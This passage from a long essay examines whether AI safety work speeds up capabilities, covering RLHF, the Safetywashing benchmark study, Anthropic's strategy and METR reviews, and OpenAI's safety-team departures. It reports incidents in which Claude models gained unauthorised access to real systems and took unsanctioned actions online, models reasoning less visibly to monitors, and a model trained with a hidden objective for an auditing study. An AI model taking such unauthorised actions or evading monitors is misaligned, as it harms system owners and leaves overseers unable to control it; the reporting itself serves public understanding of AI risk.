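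The $10 billion critic later called Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine, "economically unviable". Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, so this would support the view that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, especially since an embarrassing answer can hurt a large company more than a dull one. But the claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and another participant blamed poor training for Sydney's problems, because it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF.

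Another argument was meant to work without numbers. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if companies wouldn't have, safety researchers are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that acceleration is a harm to weigh against the benefits. He is right, but his reply also limits the defence of the work. If companies would soon have developed RLHF themselves, doing it first did less good for safety as well as less harm. The people who worked on it can't claim several years of progress on safety and only a few days of acceleration unless safety researchers used the early start much better than companies did.

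Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. But he also wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that researchers should have to explain which important failure their work addresses.

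Nobody in this exchange argued that faster progress was good in itself. Most of the participants seem to have feared powerful AI, so the exchange is better evidence of a dispute within the safety community than of one between safety and capabilities researchers. They disagreed about how to classify John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. The critic thought Schulman was motivated by safety and would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

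### Safety tests that follow capability

Tests of a method's results may not settle a dispute over whether it is safety research, because *Safetywashing* found that about half of the common safety tests largely track capability. Richard Ren and colleagues used the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

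The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, zero means no relation, and minus 100 per cent means the order is reversed. They scored every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model. They treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

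| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives good answers in a conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Wins users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Shows less stereotyping | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
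| Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The alignment tests in the table, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people prefer or are likely to prefer, and RLHF trains models to produce such answers. The more capable of the 26 models generally did better. But all of them had already had extra training to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so comparing them is weak evidence of what that training achieved. InstructGPT is better evidence, because a small model beat a much larger one after RLHF.

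Small choices about what to test can change the result. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify the right thing to do, and scores on it track capability closely. MACHIAVELLI measures whether models seek power or cause harm in text adventure games, and the more capable models tended to do worse on it. Two measures of calibration also differ sharply. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, because it depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. RMS calibration error, which measures only how well confidence matches accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

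Ren and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind reported a capability score as a safety result. The score came from a test for social bias with two parts. In one part, the questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that picks one may be relying on a stereotype. The other part supplies the missing information and serves as a control. Google DeepMind reported scores on the control questions, which had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. The researchers also complain that people often count work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even when a different author list and some rewording would make it look like an ordinary capabilities paper.

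The study is less convincing on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two sets of hard questions used in this field, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 per cent with capability, and concluded that many oversight methods are repackaged capabilities research. But a good oversight experiment needs hard questions. It could test whether a human who doesn't know the answer judges a model's claims more accurately with help than without. The difference in accuracy could measure oversight well even if the model's own score on the questions measures only capability.

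Ren and colleagues conclude that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should leave it to ordinary progress and work on problems that persist or grow. Based on these results, researchers would spend less time on common misconceptions and more on sycophancy, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge.

### Fewer failures and worse ones

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic still make a version of the claim that Ren and colleagues questioned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that they have tried to argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. The executives say more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although the consequences can be more severe when they don't.

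A newer model can fail less often but do more damage when it fails, and whether it is safer depends on how much each changes. Suppose an older model fails on one task in 100 and each failure costs $10 to fix, for an average of 10 cents a task. A newer model fails on one task in 1,000, but it works with less supervision and has access to more systems, so each failure costs $1,000, for an average of $1 a task. Users see a tenth as many failures and reasonably call the new model more reliable, but the expected damage is ten times as great. If each of its failures cost less than $100, the new model would also be safer on average.

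Events in 2026 showed how serious the failures can be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models reached the internet because an outside test environment had been set up incorrectly. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took several unauthorised actions online. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions during internal testing, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company.

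A much weaker model with the same faults could not have broken into these systems, so capability made the failures worse. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second alignment problem fits poorly with the executives' claim. A model that pursues its task very persistently may score well on instruction-following and still do something nobody wanted, because most instructions don't list everything the user would object to.

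These incidents don't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the versions customers use may be less dangerous than the incidents suggest. The incidents do show that an average score for following instructions doesn't prove that a model is safe, but they don't show that newer models cause more harm overall.

Greater capability can also weaken a safety measure that used to work. Staff often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Solving a problem without writing down every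 step is useful, but it leaves staff less reasoning to check.

The executives are probably right that much ordinary product work also makes models follow instructions better. Safety researchers are still needed to study the rare failures and the loss of readable reasoning. But their work depends on what capabilities researchers do next, since a better model can remove one safety problem and create another.

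### Safety work in the production system

RLHF moved from research into products partly through people who changed jobs inside OpenAI. Christiano recalls that some members of the research team began applying its results to production models, and that this work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe, a leader of the InstructGPT project. MATS Research found a similar division between research and production posts across frontier companies. According to its report, nobody can study the production work outside a frontier lab, and it requires engineering skills that usually take years in industry to acquire. People from external safety programmes therefore find it hard to get production jobs, although companies may consider them for research posts.

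Because of this division, a production safety engineer may work more closely with capabilities staff than with safety researchers elsewhere. Suppose a university researcher finds a way to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. An engineer at a frontier company tries it and finds that the model also refuses to explain ordinary security bugs to programmers. The engineer has to fix that before the company can use the method, and the colleagues who can help are the ones who trained the model to write code.

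Some researchers also work on the product, though. On its page *Alignment*, Anthropic describes a team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour and also develops methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". The same team works on Claude's persona, the character the assistant presents to users. Customers pay for helpfulness and a pleasant manner, so some of this team's work is part of the product.

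Interpretability research used to be further from the product. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had changed its priorities over the past year and now favoured research likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text had made more progress. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such methods, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

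Lindsey gives safety reasons for the change. Models write out less of their reasoning, so someone has to look for signs of misbehaviour in their internal activity. And after incidents like the break-ins, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. It moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems it could solve directly and measure, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) explained. Because two teams at rival companies reached similar conclusions, pressure from one company's product managers is less likely to explain the change.

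A monitor is more clearly a safety tool than RLHF is, because it looks for misbehaviour inside a model without improving the model's answers, so users have no reason to prefer a model that has one. It can still help the business, because a company that can catch dangerous behaviour may be willing to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Whether the monitor makes the public safer depends on how much it misses, and on whether managers treat it as extra protection or as a reason to release sooner.

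## Anthropic, a frontier company founded by safety researchers

A group of staff who left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to build frontier models in order to make AI safer. Some had led work that made OpenAI's models more capable, others had led safety work, and a few had done both.

### The founders' work at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously OpenAI's vice-president of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls entering the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and working on AI's risks from 2016. He and another founder, Tom Brown, co-wrote the 2017 paper that made RLHF practical. Brown was later lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were lead authors of OpenAI's main paper on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model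 improves with more data, size and computing power. On the safety side, Chris Olah led research on interpretability, and Daniela Amodei was vice-president of safety and policy.

The founders therefore don't divide neatly into safety and capabilities researchers. Scaling laws also gave every AI company a reason to buy more computing power by making the resulting gains predictable. For this reason, some people in the safety community blame the founders for speeding up AI development before they started Anthropic.

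Anthropic explained why it exists in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding. A "major reason" was its belief that safety research has to use frontier models, which requires an institution that can work with large models and also put safety first. This implies that the founders did not think OpenAI was such an institution, but the document doesn't mention OpenAI's management or any quarrel there.

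The document also shows how Anthropic classified its research in 2023. Besides capabilities research, it listed "alignment capabilities", which meant developing training methods to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tested whether those methods worked. Anthropic counted RLHF among the alignment capabilities and insisted that it was safety research, partly because later safety methods had built on it. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it publicly.

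### The argument for building frontier models

Anthropic's statements between 2023 and 2026 amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Powerful AI is probably coming soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Some of the most important safety research needs frontier models.
3. A careful company at the frontier can persuade rivals to adopt its safety practices and governments to adopt good rules.
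4. The benefits of that research and influence outweigh the harm of adding a competitor that speeds up the race.

The first premise contains a forecast that has proved correct. In 2023 Anthropic said that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and expected models to keep improving as it grew. The "whether or not" part is harder to check, because there is no record of the same years without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google would surely have continued, but they might have moved more slowly. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a company that declines to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

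In support of the second premise, Anthropic argued that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers can test this one project at a time. If they can get the same result with a small model that anyone can download, the project did not need a frontier company. Other projects do need a frontier model, which somebody has to build, but outside researchers may be able to do them if the company that built the model gives them access.

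The third premise was largely missing from the 2023 document. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the document, Matuschak asked whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why. Matuschak also complained that the company had said nothing about the incentives that would push its founders, funders and staff to accelerate.

Amodei has since described how the influence is supposed to work, calling it a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts job applicants. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down what made the difference. Amodei says those companies then almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Outsiders can check whether rivals adopted a practice after Anthropic did, but that order wouldn't prove they copied it.

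The fourth premise is the hardest to check, and the argument fails without it. A company could make accurate forecasts, do excellent safety research and influence its rivals, and still leave the world with less time to prepare. Anthropic acknowledged this "difficult trade-off" in 2023, and Amodei now writes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

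### Published research and copied practices

Anthropic has published a good deal of safety research that others can use, though people dispute how much of the company's output it makes up. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective its developers would not want. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model by searching its training data, examining its internal activity and testing its behaviour. The experiment showed which methods could help an auditor find a problem that a model's ordinary answers don't reveal. The alignment and interpretability teams wrote the paper on this experiment together.

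The company has also published assessments of its own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR, the non-profit that tests models. Four months later, METR began a pilot study of similar risks with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). Anthropic's example may have made it easier for the others to take part, but METR also deserves some of the credit for asking all four companies.

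The best-known practice that spread is the safety framework, a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

A more recent case shows how much a practice can change when a rival adopts it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that their access fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling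 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord and public pressure after a summer of incidents also gave OpenAI reasons to sign, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

Anthropic's influence on regulation is also mixed. Amodei's November essay proposes American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can speed up its own development, and a way to slow frontier AI. The legislation would leave states mostly free to pass stricter laws. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked draft bill from the company not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

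A company that helps write the rules also has a commercial interest in them. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that held every company in its present position would suit the leader best. That is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

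### Embedded auditors and a delayed training run

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

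Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Independent evaluators can see that material and give the public their conclusions. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

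Delaying the training run was a bigger sacrifice. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related work.

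Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already paused some training and cybersecurity tests after the break-ins described earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those pauses were responses to past failures, but in November the company held back a model it had not yet trained, less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

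In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. The delay does much less to give safety researchers time. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, so even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

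The transfer of staff could matter more than the delay. The 2025 spreadsheet listed only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, and although the company has probably hired more since, another 100 would still be a large addition. The transfer also shows that people can move from capabilities to safety research when their employer asks them to. A reinforcement learning engineer who spent October making Claude better at programming might have spent December training it not to break out of a test environment, using much the same skills.

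### The pledge to halt

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the most demanding promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. The company had planned such a promise in 2023, when it wrote in *Core views* that it would commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards.

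Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn’t actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog post *When Your Creator Drops Their Safety Pledge* quotes the remarks. His argument is serious because if only Anthropic stopped, other companies would build the most powerful models, and Anthropic's safety researchers would have only older ones to study.

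But the explanation also weakens the company's third premise. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would follow its example, and many did write safety frameworks. If they had also made binding promises to halt, and Anthropic had trusted those promises, Kaplan would have had less reason to worry about competitors blazing ahead. Rivals seem readier to publish a framework, which takes some staff time, than to promise to stop, which could lose them their lead.

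In November, however, Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had, and it delayed training without waiting for its rivals. The old pledge would have required something close to this. But the company now chooses the standard, the length of the delay and whether to delay at all, so outsiders cannot hold it to making the same decision again.

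Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, also reports Amodei's proposal for a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If a government passed such a law, it would restore something like the old pledge and apply it to competitors too, which would answer Kaplan's objection.

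### METR's reviews

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its answers. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even a company with many safety staff can fail to apply one of its own safeguards for 11 months, though the public knows about this failure because Anthropic disclosed it.

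In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the review is right, Anthropic's safety case gets weaker as its capabilities researchers make the models more capable.

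Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could not check most of its claims themselves. The employee-like access announced five days earlier was meant to correct that.

METR then published two studies on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could leave safety researchers less time with each generation of models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, but gave it free use of its models.

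They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on their main measure, an index that combines the results of many capability tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

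The second study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's best estimate in the private version was just under two, and that it thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also admitted in private that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could easily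 have thought the threshold was further away than it was.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good safety reason, and the company has held back capabilities research on similar grounds since at least 2023, but a company that cared only about its lead would also want to remove this information. The public can read METR's conclusions and its list of what was missing, but can't examine the evidence for the claim that matters most to the race.

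### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, the former employee who questioned Anthropic's influence on its rivals, makes a broader case against the company's record on safety. Zarkesh helped to make Anthropic's models more capable, joining in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on how models use computers and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes Anthropic's staff as altruistic and Amodei as sincere, and argues that their good intentions are part of the problem.

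If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to use powerful AI well, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify weakening a safety principle when it threatens the company's lead. They also have a reason to think badly of OpenAI and of China, because the case for racing is weaker if others can be trusted. People who have built their lives around doing good will also find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh admits recognising the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

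The letter traces the effect through changes in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. The 2023 *Core views* partly supports this history, because in it Anthropic said it had released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By 2026 Anthropic's models were among the best, and it was training the next generation before anyone else had caught up.

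Zarkesh concludes that Anthropic has significantly sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to compete. Zarkesh says Chinese companies also gained through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The letter doesn't estimate how much time was lost as a result, so it can't settle the fourth premise. It is stronger evidence of how people inside the company reason, since Zarkesh worked there for nearly two years, though other employees may have seen it differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that race pressure would make it do so.

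The letter also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for the embedded evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of researchers to safety. Zarkesh wants the company to build on these by trusting its competitors more. OpenAI had recently published figures on how well successive models predict text, a closely guarded measure of pretraining progress. Zarkesh saw this as a conciliatory gesture that could help the companies agree on a common pace.

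Amodei's November essay, published four days after the letter, is the closest thing to a reply. He accepts that leading the field accelerates it and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. A footnote adds that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, it has less need to be first, and that by leading it encourages them to race on capabilities as well as on safety.

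### A safety argument on both sides

Nothing in this history suggests that Anthropic's safety and capabilities researchers are hostile to one another. Several founders did both kinds of work, the company has moved more than 100 people from one to the other, and the former employee who criticized it in the most detail had worked on capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that safety leaders who share some of Coxon's fears, such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, said so publicly while still working at Anthropic.

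The conflict has moved into the company's decisions. Suppose Ana and Ben, who disagreed over a two-month delay, worked at Anthropic. Ben could also argue against the delay on safety grounds, because if a rival takes the lead, Anthropic will attract fewer researchers and have less influence over industry practice and legislation. Ana would have to show both that the model is dangerous and that the delay is worth the lost influence. She can test the first claim, but the second depends on guesses about what competitors and governments will do.

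That makes the company's motives hard to judge from any single decision. Anthropic gave a safety reason for dropping the pledge to halt, for redacting METR's evidence and for delaying the training run, but the first two decisions also protected its commercial position. The delay is the best evidence that Anthropic can choose safety over its commercial interests when they conflict, because it put the company's lead at risk. Outside evaluators could make later decisions easier to judge if Anthropic lets them publish enough of what they find.

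## OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021, but arguments over safety continued there. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams working on the long-term effects of AI, and in August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had split up a fourth. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. These events are strong evidence that a frontier company and its safety staff can be in conflict, though the staff mostly clashed with executives rather than with capabilities researchers.

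### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Shapira reported that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the team had four years to find ways of controlling superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist. So one of the people most responsible for the company's capabilities research also co-led its most ambitious safety project. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* nevertheless described the team as a check on the researchers developing OpenAI's models, a role likely to cause friction.

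OpenAI promised the team a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike later called this "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that it kept some safety-minded staff from leaving. He made the remark to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length.

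About six people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that the company never gave the team the computing power it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team received far less than 20%, through a regular budget that the company revised every quarter. Researchers could request extra processors between budgets, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Fortune's questions.

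Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The team's researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

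The two percentages have different bases, since the promised 20 per cent was of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the 1 to 2 per cent was of the company's total. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the promised share. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, five units a year, or one or two units a year until a large final allocation. At five units a year, 1 to 2 per cent of the company's total would have been enough only if that total had grown to between 250 and 500 units within ten months. If the large allocation was to come last, most of the promised computing power was not yet due when OpenAI closed the team. But that schedule would have been little use to a team with a four-year deadline, and all of Kahn's sources said the team never had anything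 close to 20 per cent.

A boardroom dispute may explain part of the team's shortage of computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get computing power after that, because nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had begun before the vote.

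Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" (quoted in Nolan, 2025) and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

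Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities", and put more weight on testing models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. A reasonable person could hold this view of which safety research to do, but it left little room for a team whose whole purpose was to prepare for systems that did not yet exist.

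In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered a kinder explanation, that researchers might do more good inside the main research organisation than "cloistered" in a separate team. This could be true of the 25 people who moved, but it doesn't explain why executives had refused the team's requests while it still existed.

Most of the evidence about Superalignment comes from people who spoke anonymously. Some told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that clause and that the company had never enforced it. The accounts of the computing budget still agree on the main point, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name.

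### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about 16 remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as humans.

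Kokotajlo based his estimate on his own knowledge of the company, where he worked from 2022 until April 2024. He counted only people preparing for future systems, not those working on the safety of existing products. The ten departures Goldman names, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, would account for most of the fall.

The starting figure of 30 is probably rough. If it included all 25 people still on the Superalignment team in May, only about five others at OpenAI were working on long-term risks. But the company also had an AGI Readiness team, and safety researchers had been leaving several different teams. He may have applied a stricter test than team membership. He was also counting how many of an existing group had stayed, so the 16 may not include new recruits. The estimate is therefore fair evidence of how many experienced people left, but weak evidence of how many safety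 researchers OpenAI employed afterwards.

Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who left, and he was hardly neutral. He felt strongly enough to give up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

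An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial. Kokotajlo himself said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so closing the team had not stopped all of its research.

Two months later Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned, and OpenAI closed that team too. Brundage cited limits on what he could publish and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He also warned that companies have more reason to cut corners when nobody can verify how safe their rivals' systems are, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024). He was therefore objecting partly to OpenAI's publishing rules and partly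 to race pressure, which no single company controls. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, left soon after. She had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", according to Futurism.

### Mission Alignment and the changes of 2026

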